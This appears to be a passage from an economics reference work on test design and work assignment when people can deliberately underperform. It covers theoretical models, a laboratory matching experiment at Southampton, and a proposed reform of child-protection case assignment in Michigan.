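| Good, first kind | 30 | 50% | 35% |
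| Good, second kind | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| Bad | 50 | 40% | 40% |

The examiner could get the noisier task's results from the informative one by randomly recording 10 percent of successes and 60 percent of failures as successes. The examiner therefore can't learn anything from the noisier task that they couldn't learn from the informative one.

On the informative task, however, good candidates succeed 38 percent of the time on average and bad ones 40 percent, so failure is a better sign of a good candidate than success. If everyone tried, the examiner could pass those who failed, on average 31 good candidates and 30 bad ones. But once candidates know that failure is rewarded, they all fail on purpose, and the examiner passes all 100. Rewarding success is even worse, because it passes 19 good candidates and 20 bad ones.

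On the noisier task, good candidates succeed 41 percent of the time and bad ones 40 percent. The examiner can now pass those who succeed, which everyone is willing to try to do, and on average she passes 20.5 good candidates and 20 bad ones. Her net gain is half a candidate. It would be one if people tried at the informative task whatever the rule, but because they respond to the rule, half is the best she can do.

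Deb and Stewart show that this problem can arise with any task at which some bad candidate does better than some good one. For each such task, there is a less informative task and a mix of candidates for which the examiner shouldn't use the more informative one throughout. The more informative task can still be a good choice, because in many groups the good candidates who are weak at it will be too rare to matter.

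### Questions that let candidates sort themselves

A question that everyone can answer reveals nothing about ability if everyone tries, but it can be useful if candidates choose whether to answer it correctly. In another of Deb and Stewart's examples, the test has three fixed questions, and everyone can answer the first. There are two kinds of good candidate. One always gets the second question right and has an even chance on the third, and the other always gets the third right and has an even chance on the second. Bad candidates have an even chance on both.

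If the examiner ignores the first question, her best rule is to pass anyone who gets at least one of the other two right. All the good candidates then pass, but so do 75 percent of the bad ones. She does better if she lets candidates use the first question to choose how she will judge the other two. Candidates who get the first question right must then get the second right and the third wrong, and those who get it wrong must do the reverse. All the good candidates still pass, giving wrong answers on purpose where necessary, but only 50 percent of the bad ones do.

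The examiner might learn more about ability from a first question that almost nobody could answer, but candidates couldn't use it to choose. The examiner would therefore prefer the question that everyone can answer.

Offering candidates a choice of tests is a simpler way for the examiner to ask them directly. Deb and Stewart give an example with an easy task and a hard task, two rounds and two kinds of good candidate. The stronger kind never fails the easy task. The best single test starts with the easy task, repeats it after a success and switches to the hard one after a failure. Alternatively, candidates can choose between two easy tasks, both of which they must pass, and two hard tasks, of which they must pass only one.

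| | Pass rate with the best single test | Pass rate with a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good, stronger | 100% | 100% |
| Good, weaker | 16% | 27.75% |
| Bad | 1.9% | 1.99% |

The weaker good candidates benefit most because the bad ones are hopeless at the hard task. As in the matching mechanism, people say what suits them instead of showing it by performing badly. A choice of tests doesn't help if there is only one kind of good candidate, or if group monotonicity holds and one task is the most informative.

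All these results assume that everyone wants to pass, which is often untrue when passing means getting more work. Deb and Stewart consider a case in which passing leads to one department and failing to another, and each candidate prefers the department where the examiner wants her. Half the candidates belong in each. On one task, candidates who belong in the first department succeed 80 percent of the time and the others 10 percent. On an easier task, both groups succeed 90 percent of the time if they try, so the results would be useless if everyone tried to pass. The examiner still prefers the easier task, because candidates who want to fail do so on purpose, and 90 percent of the others pass instead of 80.

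Holding back is harmless here because the candidates and the examiner want the same thing. In the two-worker example, worker 1 wants a different task from the one the planner wants her to do, so if an easy test let her choose, she would end up with the wrong task.

### Keeping to the announced test

An examiner has no reason to change a test after announcing it if group monotonicity holds and one task is the most informative. In the last round, candidates try because she passes those who seem good, so she sets the most informative task whatever has happened before. Failing in the second-to-last round can't change the last task, so candidates try in that round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

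In other cases, the best test depends on a promise that the examiner would like to break. Deb and Stewart give an example with three rounds and these candidates:

| | Share of candidates | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, outstanding | 6% | 100% | 50% |
| Good, ordinary | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| Bad | 50% | 50% | 40% |

If everyone always tried, the examiner would do best to set three harder tasks and pass anyone who succeeded at two or more. Half of the good candidates and 35.2 percent of the bad ones would pass. But she can do better with a test in which most candidates begin by failing on purpose. It offers two ways to pass: succeed at three easier tasks, or fail one easier task and one harder task, then succeed at a second harder task.

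Outstanding candidates take the first route and always pass. The rest fail the first two tasks on purpose, and then 50 percent of the ordinary good candidates and 40 percent of the bad ones pass. The examiner passes more bad candidates than before, but she gains more from the extra outstanding ones than she loses, so her average payoff rises from 0.074 to 0.080.

Now suppose that outstanding candidates succeed at the easier task 99.9 percent of the time instead of always. Very occasionally, one will succeed at the first task and fail the second. The examiner then knows that the candidate is outstanding, since everyone else fails the first task on purpose, but the rules require her to fail the candidate. The test works only if she is willing to do so. If people expect her to make an exception, the other candidates will try at the first task, fail the second on purpose and pass as if they were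 outstanding.

### Tests that bad candidates can pass by working harder

In Deb and Stewart's model, a candidate can perform below her ability but not above it. In two recent papers, candidates can spend resources to look better than they are.

Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study an employer who keeps a new worker on probation until she decides to hire or fire him. A good worker always works hard. A bad worker can imitate him, but this costs c per unit of time. The employer chooses how often the test will catch hard work (a pass, which leads to hiring) or a lack of it (a fail, which leads to firing). She learns nothing from the test if the bad worker imitates the good one. He won't do so as long as

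pass rate × his gain from a pass + fail rate × his loss from a fail ≤ c

This limits how much the employer can learn at a time. Suppose being hired is worth 10 to the bad worker, being fired is worth −2, staying on probation is currently worth 0, and imitating a good worker lowers his payoff by 2 a month. (These numbers are this reference's own.) If the employer tests only for good work, the test can produce at most 0.2 passes a month, or one every five months on average. If the employer tests only for bad work, the test can produce up to one fail a month, because the worker would lose only 2 by failing but gain 10 by passing.

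The good worker is better at every test here, but the most informative test isn't the best one because it would make the bad worker imitate him. Deb and Stewart's result therefore depends on candidates being unable to perform above their ability. Commitment also matters more here than in their monotone case. Cetemen and Dilmé find that an employer who can't commit weakens an active test as probation goes on. An employer who can commit keeps the test constant, and may have to keep withholding a permanent job from someone who is almost certainly good.

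Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, consider candidates who must meet two standards and can, at a cost, change how they appear. The examiner's priority is to accept no unqualified candidate. The best design depends on whether the change is real. If candidates only fake their qualities, the examiner should set tests stricter than the true standards and give them in a fixed order. The strict tests keep out unqualified candidates, and the fixed order partly offsets this strictness by letting qualified candidates prepare for one test at a time.

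If candidates really improve, the examiner should test them on both qualities at once, using her true standards. Otherwise, they might improve one quality for its test and let it slip before the next. For example, a bank could buy liquid assets to pass a liquidity test, then sell them to pass a leverage test. In either design, a candidate has to pass both tests, so nobody can gain by failing the first one on purpose.

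## A laboratory test: effort when performance decides one's teammate

Managers often use past results to form teams, and a worker who shares her team's pay wants a strong partner. If the manager pairs the weakest performers with the strongest, the worker can get a strong partner by doing badly. She gains a better teammate instead of a better task, but she misleads the manager in the same way.

Gall, Hu and Vlassopoulos (2019), in *Dynamic Incentive Effects of Assignment Mechanisms*, tested this with 192 students at the University of Southampton. Each session had 16 students and three rounds, each with a different task. The tasks were moving sliders on a screen to exactly the halfway mark, counting the zeros in small grids, and using a code table to turn three-letter words into numbers.

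After two minutes of practice, each student worked alone for four minutes. The computer then paired the students, and partners worked on the same task for another four minutes at separate screens. At the end, the computer picked one round at random, and each partner earned 40 pence for every point of the pair's average score in that round.

Forty-eight students worked under each of four rules, which they knew from the start:

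- *Strong with weak.* The best first-stage scorer gets the worst as a partner, the second best gets the second worst, and so on.
- *Like with like.* The best gets the second best, the third best gets the fourth, and so on.
- *Random.* First-stage scores don't affect who gets whom.
- *Random plus pay.* Partners are random, but first-stage scores can earn money too. The computer picks one of the two stages and pays 40 pence a point for it.

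Under the first three rules, the students earned nothing for working alone. Partners couldn't help each other, so a good partner raised a student's pay but not her score.

### An example with four workers

Suppose four workers would score 40, 30, 20 and 10 at full effort, and all of them do their best in the team stage because it pays. (The example is this reference's own.) Under the strong-with-weak rule, each can try to come last in the first stage:

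| | Full-effort score | Partner's score if all four try | Partner's score if only this worker comes last on purpose | Gain in the pair's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 40 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Gus | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Hana | 20 | 30 | 40 | 5 |
| Ivan | 10 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Everyone wants to be last, so first-stage scores fall towards zero. If all four workers score zero, the computer breaks the tie at random, so partners are random too. One worker, say Fay, can then start working without loss, because her partner will still be chosen at random from the other three. But if Gus also works, he gives up his chance of getting Fay, and his partner's expected score falls from 23.3 to 15. In one possible equilibrium, therefore, Fay works for practice while the others do nothing.

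Matching like with like has the opposite effect. Fay and Gus are partners, but if Gus fell to third place, he would be paired with Ivan instead, and his pair's average would drop by 15 points. Under random matching, a worker's score doesn't affect who her partner is, so practice is her only reason to work unpaid.

Gall and colleagues derive the same pattern for a very large group. Let θ be a worker's ability and λ the amount that each unit of first-stage effort adds to her ability in the team stage. Her first-stage effort is then

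- random: λθ/8
- like with like: θ × [3λ + √(9λ² + 64)] / 16
- strong with weak: zero if her ability is below a cutoff, and λθ/8 if it is above

The model predicts that workers who expect a partner like themselves will put in far more unpaid effort than workers who expect a random one, almost ten times as much if λ is 0.5.

### Output before and after the match

The students' average scores per task were as follows (the totals are this reference's own):

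| Rule | Working alone | Team stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong with weak | 18.93 | 25.12 | 44.05 |
| Random | 23.58 | 25.31 | 48.89 |
| Like with like | 24.70 | 25.82 | 50.52 |
| Random plus pay | 24.73 | 25.65 | 50.38 |

Pairing strong students with weak ones lowered first-stage scores by 20 percent compared with random matching (p < 0.001). Standard errors that allow for repeated scores from the same student imply a drop of between 9 and 31 percent.

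Matching like with like raised first-stage scores by about 5 percent, as did pay. Neither increase was significant in simple comparisons of averages (p = 0.15 for matching and 0.11 for pay). The effect of pay was significant in some regressions, but these rely on differences between only 12 sessions. The data are compatible with a gain of up to 12 percent from matching like with like, so the experiment doesn't show that the rule has no effect.

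The gain was far less than tenfold, probably because students already worked hard without pay. Under random matching, their unpaid scores were 93 percent of their paid ones. They had little else to do, and they knew that the computer would tell them their rank. Only the slower half of the students, judged by team-stage scores, seem to have had much room to improve. Matching like with like raised their first-stage scores by about 14 or 15 percent, as did paying them, while the faster half didn't improve.

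Pairing strong workers with weak ones reduced total output over both stages by about 10 percent compared with random matching. Team-stage scores hardly differed between the rules, so the team stage did not make up for the loss in the first stage. However, the experiment left little room for a gain because partners worked separately. In a real team, a weak worker might learn from a strong one. To make up for the loss, such learning would have to raise team output by about 18 percent if the two stages were equally long, or by 2 percent if the team stage were ten times as long as the first.

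### Holding back or simply not trying

A student may score low in the first stage because she wants a strong partner or because she sees no point in working without reward. Two comparisons between the rules can distinguish these motives.

Students earned nothing in the first stage under either strong with weak or random matching. The only difference was that a low score brought a better partner under strong with weak, and students responded by holding back, scoring 4.65 points lower on average. Removing first-stage pay under random matching lowered scores by only 1.15 points. About four-fifths of the gap between strong with weak and random plus pay therefore comes from the matching rule, and one-fifth from the lack of pay.

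Some of the students who scored less may have lost interest because the rule penalized good work, rather than held back to get a better partner. About 8 percent of students scored zero under the strong-with-weak rule, compared with about 1 percent under the other rules, and the extra zeros look deliberate. By this reference's estimate, though, they account for only a little over a third of the drop. Most of it came from students who did some work but less than they could.

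Gall and colleagues also asked students to guess which quarter of the ranking they were in. Strong with weak lowered scores by 28 percent among those who guessed correctly in at least two of the three rounds, and by 7 percent among the rest. Students who understood their position may have been better at exploiting the rule, but some may instead have guessed correctly because they had held back. They guessed after the first stage, when anyone who had just scored zero on purpose could easily tell that she was in the bottom quarter. The accurate group included 26 of the 48 students under strong with weak, compared with 18 of 48 under random matching.

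Evidence of intent is clearer when a rule has a known threshold. In Cardella and Depew's envelope-stuffing experiment, 36 percent of workers whose pay rate would fall if they completed more than 29 envelopes completed 28 or 29, compared with 2 percent of those on a fixed rate. A bored or tired worker would have no reason to stop there. Under the strong-with-weak rule, the score needed to come last depends on everyone else's scores, so there is no obvious number at which to look for a cluster.

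A manager without a comparison group might check whether output recovers once assignments are final. When strong performers were matched with weak ones, scores rose by 33 percent from the first stage to the second. But pay also started in the second stage, and scores rose by 7 percent under random matching. The manager would therefore overestimate the effect of holding back if she attributed the whole 33 percent rise to it.

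### Strong performers held back most

The model predicts that when strong workers are paired with weak ones, less able workers will do nothing while more able ones work normally. In the experiment, the faster half of the students reduced their scores by 23 percent and the slower half by 16 percent.

The four-worker example suggests why. If everyone else does their best, Fay and Gus gain twice as much as Hana by coming last, and Ivan gains nothing. Students may have considered what they could gain if others worked normally, without working out what would happen if everyone held back. If so, strong performers would be the most likely to hold back.

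Holding back also makes the ranking much less useful. The correlation between students' ranks in the two stages was 0.37 under strong-with-weak matching, compared with 0.87 under random matching. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same.) The computer was programmed to pair strong students with weak ones, but some of the apparently weak students were strong ones who had held back. In the team stage, the gap between partners' scores was similar to the gap under random matching, so a manager who wanted balanced teams could have assigned partners at random and avoided losing a fifth of the first-stage output.

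Paying for first-stage work might make the strong-with-weak rule more effective, but Gall and colleagues didn't test the two together. In the four-worker example, suppose a first-stage point pays at least half as much as a point of the team average. Nobody can then gain by holding back while the others do their best, since the lost pay at least cancels the benefit of a better partner. (This ignores the effort a worker saves.)

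Gall and colleagues suggest that future experiments could let participants rank possible partners and use a matching algorithm. This would give people a reason to look good. But because they would all want the strongest partners, the algorithm would tend to pair people of similar strength, and the manager would have to give up balanced teams.

### Similar experiments

Cardella and Depew also estimated how much workers' later output falls when holding back leaves them with less practice. In the second period, workers who could keep their pay rate by restricting output completed 39.8 envelopes, about five fewer than those on a fixed rate. Some of them had lost the higher rate, which might have made them less motivated. To check this, they ran another version with 51 people in which everyone's rate fell by half regardless of output. These workers still completed 43.6 envelopes. Lost practice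 therefore seems to explain a drop of at least 3.8 envelopes, or about 9 percent.

The Southampton students showed no such loss in the team stage, probably because their tasks gave them less to learn. When they earned money in both stages, their scores improved by 1 to 8 percent, depending on the task. Workers on the fixed envelope rate improved by 29 percent.

Merewood (2022), in *Essays on the Determinants of Student Achievement*, ran an online experiment on sorting people into ability groups, as many schools do. When people could move between groups often, overall effort rose. High-ability participants tried harder, and low-ability participants didn't try less. In the Southampton experiment, the slower students tried harder when paired with others of similar ability. Both experiments suggest that sorting by ability needn't discourage effort, though they differ in which people it motivated.

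### Small stakes and a rule that everyone understood

The Southampton students had modest sums at stake. A partner who scored ten points more was worth £2 if the computer picked that round for payment, or about 67 pence on average. Each partnership lasted four minutes, so students didn't have to consider how a low score would affect their reputation or future career. With more at stake, they might have held back more to get a good partner, or held back less because they wanted to protect their reputation.

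The experiment may also understate how much lack of pay matters. Four minutes of unpaid work is easy to tolerate, particularly in a laboratory with nothing else to do. Workers in a month-long unpaid trial might do much less even if their results had no effect on their later assignments. All three tasks were also simple, repetitive and solitary, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a project needs different skills or when a weak partner slows a strong one down.

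The rule pairing strong with weak participants lowered first-stage scores by 22 percent on the sliders and 23 percent on the grids, but only 13 percent on the word codes. Gall and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the word codes offering less scope for learning, which their model predicts would weaken the effect. But measured improvement didn't differ significantly between the grids and the word codes, so this explanation is uncertain.

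Students also knew exactly how the rule worked, because the experimenters gave them written instructions, read these aloud and made everyone complete a quiz. Workers in an ordinary firm may not notice that they could benefit from producing less. Abeler and colleagues studied 1,294 new warehouse workers, some of whom had a pay scheme in which working faster raised their later targets. Those workers reduced output by only 0.1 percent, which was not statistically significant, although a model predicted that fully rational workers would reduce it by at least 5.5 percent. In a second experiment lasting ten months, the reduction was still only 1 percent.

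The firm's workers did respond to incentives they could see, since output had risen by 12.5 percent when the firm added bonuses with fixed targets to hourly pay. In an online follow-up, 19 percent of workers mentioned the effect on later pay when describing the best way to work under the complicated scheme, compared with 44 percent under a simpler one. Managers are therefore more likely to see a drop like the one in Southampton when workers can easily tell how a low score will benefit them.

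## Assigning child-protection cases by investigators' measured performance

If a planner ignores results when assigning work, nobody can get a better task by doing badly. Child-protection offices in Michigan mostly assign cases this way. When a local office receives a report of abuse or neglect, it gives the case to the investigator at the top of a list, who then moves to the bottom. The investigator finds out what happened and decides whether the child can safely stay at home or should go into foster care.

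In *Reforming Rotations*, Baron, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose replacing this rotation with a system that sends investigators more of the cases they are good at, without making any investigator worse off. They have simulated the reform with Michigan's records, but no office has tried it.

### What rotation leaves unused

In the long run, rotation gives everyone the same number of cases and the same mix of hard and easy ones, but some investigators handle hard cases much better than their colleagues, and some mind them much less. Highsmith (2026), in *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design*, proves that rotation almost certainly leaves some worthwhile swaps unmade if it runs long enough. Two workers can both gain by trading whenever they differ in how much they mind one kind of case relative to another.

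Supervisors could instead give hard cases to the people who handle them best. Highsmith quotes a survey by Steen and Stewart in which this left experienced workers "overwhelmed" by one difficult case after another. Overload is a serious problem for agencies that already struggle to keep staff. In Michigan, investigators whose cases were one standard deviation riskier than average were about two and a half times as likely to leave at any given time.

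### Measuring mistakes that nobody can see

An investigator can mistakenly leave a child at home who is then maltreated again, or remove a child who would have been safe there. Baron and colleagues measure the first mistake by whether a new investigation starts within six months. Nobody can observe the second directly, because it depends on what would have happened if the child had stayed home.

Rotation helps solve this problem because it gives investigators in the same office similar cases, so about the same share of the children each one sees would be maltreated if left at home. In Baron and colleagues' example, one investigator removes 2 percent of children and misses maltreatment in 9 percent of cases, while another removes 3 percent and misses 8 percent. The second removes one percentage point more children and misses maltreatment in one point fewer cases, so both must wrongly remove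 the same share of children. The comparison gives the difference between their wrongful removal rates but not the rates themselves. The agency needs only the difference to decide who should get which cases.

Baron and colleagues count a missed case as a quarter as bad as a wrongful removal. Their score, for which lower is better, is then

score = share of children removed + 1.25 × share of cases with missed maltreatment

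The first investigator scores 0.1325 and the second 0.13 (this reference's own calculation), so the second is slightly better. The agency would have to choose the weights, but investigators' ranking changed little when Baron and colleagues roughly halved or doubled the weight on missed cases.

They score each investigator separately on hard and easy cases. Hard cases are the quarter with the highest predicted risk of further maltreatment, based on what the office knows when the report comes in. Given one child who was investigated again and one who wasn't, the prediction rates the first as riskier only 63 percent of the time. The scores still reveal real differences between investigators. Investigators who were one standard deviation better at hard cases relative to easy ones wrongly removed 2.3 percentage points fewer children in hard cases, where the average was 4 percent. They were no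 better than their colleagues at easy cases.

### How many easy cases make up for a hard one

Baron and colleagues require that no investigator be worse off than under rotation. They measure workload in easy cases:

workload = (burden of a hard case × number of hard cases) + number of easy cases

Suppose Julia handles 10 hard and 30 easy cases a year, and finds a hard case as burdensome as 1.9 easy ones. Her workload is 49. If the agency sends her 10 more hard cases, it has to take away 19 easy ones to keep her workload the same. (Julia and her colleagues below are invented, as are their numbers.)

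A simpler reform would keep her total at 40 cases and take away only 10 easy ones, which would raise her workload to 58. *Mechanism Reform for Task Allocation* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, points out that such a reform makes hard-case specialists worse off if hard cases are more work. In the newer version's simulations, treating all cases as equally burdensome raised workloads by at least 10 percent for 27 percent of investigators. Investigators in the top quarter for both relative skill at hard cases and dislike of them were 60 percent worse off. Investigators who expected this would have a strong reason to look less able.

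The agency can't look up how much Julia minds hard cases. Baron and colleagues call preferences "inherently unobservable" and treat them as investigators' private information. In their survey of Michigan investigators, respondents would on average trade one hard case for about 3.6 easy ones, but answers varied widely. About 87 percent preferred a dozen easy cases to a dozen hard ones. If the agency asked Julia how many easy cases she would trade for a hard one, and took away that many for each hard case she took on, she could say 3 when her true answer is 1.9.

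### How the trades work

The proposed system lets investigators choose between trades instead. Public-sector pay scales are rigid, so easy cases do the job that a bonus did in the matching mechanism. The agency takes these steps:

1. It scores each investigator on hard and easy cases.
2. It offers each of them two personal exchange rates. One is the number of easy cases she can drop for each extra hard case. The other, which is at least as high, is the number of easy cases she must take on for each hard case she gives up.
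3. Each investigator chooses to take more hard cases, give some up or keep her present share.
4. The agency decides how much each person trades, so that all the cases have an investigator and the expected cost of mistakes is as low as possible. This gives each person a target number of hard and easy cases.
5. When a case arrives, it goes to whoever has received the smallest fraction of her target for that kind of case. Someone with 10 of her 20 hard cases comes before someone with 6 of 10.

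The agency uses the rates to steer investigators towards cases they handle well. If Julia is good at hard cases, it lets her drop more easy cases for each hard case she takes on, and makes her take more easy cases for each hard case she gives up.

She has no reason to lie about her preferences, because her answer doesn't change the rates. If giving up one hard case at the offered rate is worthwhile, giving up several is better still. At worst, the agency can't arrange the trade and she keeps her present share. Valenzuela-Stookey (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice*, shows that menus of this general form are essentially the only ones in a broad class with such a simple guarantee. His model takes each worker's performance as known, so the guarantee covers lying about preferences but not deliberate underperformance.

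### Simulated results

Baron and colleagues used 322,758 investigations by 908 investigators between 2008 and 2016. They worked out the assignments from half of each investigator's cases and tested them on the other half. They took preferences from the survey. The table compares the results with an equal split of hard and easy cases, which is what rotation produces on average.

| | All counties | All counties, if the agency knew everyone's preferences | Five largest counties |
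|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | −13.9% | −39.2% | −23.1% |
| Missed maltreatment | −1.5% | −4.3% | −2.3% |
| All removals | −2.6% | −6.6% | −5.4% |

In the first column, investigators miss 755 fewer cases of maltreatment, so they correctly remove 755 more children. Since they also remove 262 fewer children in total, wrongful removals must fall by 1,017. The margin of error is wide. By this reference's calculation from the standard error, the data are compatible with a fall of about 7 to 20 percent.

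The second column shows how much the agency loses by not knowing investigators' preferences. The agency has to offer rates that leave some investigators better off than necessary, while others turn down trades that would have reduced mistakes. The gains are larger in big counties, probably because an investigator who wants to give up hard cases can more easily find a colleague to take them.

Investigators' workloads fall by about 9 percent on average, and 26 percent of investigators benefit by at least 10 percent. Because the agency can't predict exactly which cases will arrive, a few investigators are slightly worse off, but only about one in a hundred loses more than the equivalent of 3.4 easy cases out of an average workload of 562.

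The gains would be about a third smaller if investigators who were relatively good at hard cases also tended to dislike them strongly. Baron and colleagues found no sign of this when they looked at which investigators left the job. All these simulations assume that the new system doesn't change how well each investigator performs.

### Does Julia still have a reason to look less able?

If the agency knew that Julia's rate was 1.9, it could keep her workload at 49 whatever mix of cases it gave her, and she would gain nothing by either hiding or showing her skill at hard cases. But the agency doesn't know her rate, and the rates it offers depend on her record.

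Baron and colleagues recognize that investigators might do worse on purpose to get a lighter workload, but they argue that "the scope for such manipulation is limited". They prove that an investigator who has chosen honestly can't gain by doing slightly worse on the kind of case she receives. For example, an investigator who takes on hard cases can drop more easy cases for each hard one if she is good at hard cases. The proof makes assumptions about how preferences vary and, when no two investigators perform equally well, allows for at most two exceptions.

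The paper's result does not rule out that an investigator could gain by asking for cases she dislikes and then handling them badly, although the paper notes that this would have a downside for her. It calls the result "a real, albeit qualified, restriction" on manipulation and acknowledges that it does not "explicitly model the decision to exert effort". The paper therefore leaves open how investigators would behave once their performance affected which cases they were assigned.

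Julia's problem is that she wants to give up hard cases, and the price depends on how good she is at them. Suppose that the burden of a hard case varies evenly between 1 and 2 easy cases across investigators, which is one of the distributions Baron and colleagues simulate. Let r be what the agency gains when Julia handles one more hard case, divided by what it gains when she handles one more easy case. For values of r between 1 and 2, the best rates for the agency are

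easy cases dropped for each extra hard case = √r

easy cases added for each hard case given up = 1 + r/2

(This reference derived these formulas from the paper's optimization problem. They assume that the office is large enough to complete every trade.)

If Julia does her best, r is 1.6 and she has to take on 1.8 easy cases for each hard one she gives up. If she does badly enough on hard cases to lower r to 1.2, she has to take on only 1.6 easy cases. The next table compares her with two colleagues, Kira and Lena, who have the same skills and the same current share of cases.

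| | Burden of a hard case | Workload under rotation | Workload after doing her best | Workload after holding back on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julia | 1.9 | 49 | 48 | 46 |
| Kira | 1.7 | 47 | 47 | 46 |
| Lena | 1.05 | 40.5 | 35.4 | 39.3 |

The no-one-worse-off condition guarantees that each investigator is at least as well off as under rotation, whatever she does. Julia and Kira can still gain by hiding their skill. Lena doesn't mind hard cases and loses by looking bad at them.

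The theorem covers only small changes, so Kira's case doesn't contradict it. At a rate of 1.8 easy cases for each hard one, she prefers to keep her present share, and a slightly worse record would make no difference. She benefits only once the rate falls below 1.7.

Julia's temptation to do hard cases badly depends on timing. Once she has traded them away, she can't hold back on them, and good work on easy cases earns her better terms. But the agency has to get its first scores from rotation, while she still has hard cases. New recruits would face the same temptation, because Baron and colleagues suggest keeping them on rotation until the agency has enough data to assess them. The agency could also keep giving everyone some cases of each kind to update the scores, but this would let people like Julia continue to hold back.

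In a small office, Julia has another reason to look bad at hard cases. If the agency can't relieve every investigator who wants to give them up, it reduces mistakes most by relieving those who handle them worst.

An investigator could benefit even more from a very large drop in performance. In the model, the agency gives no cases to someone who is bad enough at both kinds, and her pay doesn't change. A real agency would be more likely to retrain or dismiss her, but the model doesn't include these possibilities.

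### What would discourage holding back

To underperform deliberately, an investigator would have to remove safe children or leave others in danger. Many would presumably refuse to do this for a slightly lighter workload. Those willing would also have to keep it up for a long time, because Baron and colleagues scored only investigators with at least 200 cases, including at least 50 hard ones. Highsmith puts the median American caseworker at 55 cases a year, so reaching 200 would take more than three and a half years. The formula for the rates is complicated, and the warehouse workers in Abeler and colleagues' study barely responded to a similarly obscure incentive. But investigators don't need to understand the formula if word gets round that people who do badly on hard cases can give them up on favorable terms.

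The agency could limit itself to records from before it announced the reform. The 2008 to 2016 data are safe from strategic underperformance because nobody had a reason to influence the exchange rates then. But the records would become less useful as investigators gained experience, and they wouldn't cover new recruits.

If the agency used later records, it might mistake the effects of holding back for evidence that the reform worked. Suppose investigators who disliked hard cases handled them badly in the run-up to the reform. Mistakes would then fall when other investigators took over those cases, but part of the fall would only reverse the harm caused by the prospect of reform.

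A change to the rates could remove much of the temptation. The agency could base the rate for taking extra hard cases only on performance on hard cases, and the rate for giving them up only on performance on easy cases. Julia would then pay the same price however badly she did on hard cases, and Lena would still benefit from doing them well. The agency would also have to decide by lot or by turns whose trades went through when it couldn't arrange them all. The disadvantage is that it could no longer charge people more for giving up hard cases they handle well, so it would lose some of the gain in the simulations. (This change is this reference's own suggestion, and nobody has simulated it.)

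### Rotation as a safeguard

Plain rotation assigns cases without using performance data, so investigators can't manipulate their assignments by underperforming. This also makes their records more trustworthy for other purposes, such as deciding who needs training. But plain rotation gives investigators no extra reason to do well, unlike Ji and Vong's rotation, which relieves a worker only after a good result.

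This protection depends on the office following the list strictly. Some supervisors instead give the next case to whoever has the fewest open cases, according to the survey Highsmith quotes. An investigator can then avoid new cases by closing old ones slowly, as the emergency physicians did by delaying discharges. Michigan also makes exceptions to its rotation. Reports of sexual abuse tend to go to more experienced investigators, and a new report about a recently investigated child usually goes back to the same investigator.

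Highsmith proposes a system that takes workers' preferences into account but still ignores their individual performance. Workers report their preferences among types of case and receive equal budgets of artificial currency. The system then adjusts the budgets until every worker can expect the same number of cases. Workers would gain nothing by underperforming, because their results don't affect which cases they get.

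The system spends each worker's budget on chances of getting the future cases she prefers. A worker may gain by exaggerating those preferences, though Highsmith shows that she is unlikely to gain much in a large enough office where everyone gets the same expected number of cases. The greater risk is to the children. If investigators prefer the cases they handle worst, perhaps because those take less effort, giving them those cases will lead to more mistakes. Highsmith therefore suggests that an agency first survey its workers and compare their preferences with existing records, to predict whether the work would get better or worse.
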